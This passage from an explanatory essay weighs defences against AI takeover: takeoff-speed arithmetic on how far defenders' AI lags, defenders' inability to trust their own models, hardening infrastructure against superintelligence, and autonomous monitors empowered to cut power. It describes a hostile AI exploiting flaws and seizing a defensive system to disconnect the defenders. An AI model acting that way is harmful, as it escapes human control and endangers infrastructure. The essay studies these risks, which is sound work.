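Companies already worry about this delay. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The warning was about people using AI in attacks, but an AI acting on its own could exploit the same flaws.

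Buterin's argument also depends on how fast takeoff is. Suppose the defenders' best AI is three months behind the dangerous one. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the dangerous AI's software is about 1.6 times as efficient as theirs, and the defenders could make up for that with more chips. If efficiency doubles every week, three months is 13 doublings, and the dangerous AI's software is about 8,000 times as efficient. So defensive AI would help most in a slow takeoff, when people would probably have longer to respond anyway.

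The defenders might also be unable to trust their own AI. If the world's most capable model is the dangerous one, the company that built it can't safely ask it for help, and the company's other models might have similar faults. A rival's model might be safer to use, but the rival would have to be willing to share it during a crisis.

Researchers disagree about how effective defences could be. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, discusses an optimistic RAND paper on protecting critical infrastructure in the United States from a superintelligence. The post points out that if this worked, it would also protect people from terrorists or hostile states that used a superintelligence as a weapon. But the defences would have to withstand an AI much cleverer than the people who designed them.

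To respond as quickly as an AI could attack, people might have to let defensive AI act without asking them first. Anthropic's new monitors already act this way on a small scale. A government could give a similar system the power to disconnect data centres or parts of the power grid. That would save hours or days of deliberation, but a false alarm could cause a blackout, and a hostile AI that took over the system could disconnect the defenders instead.
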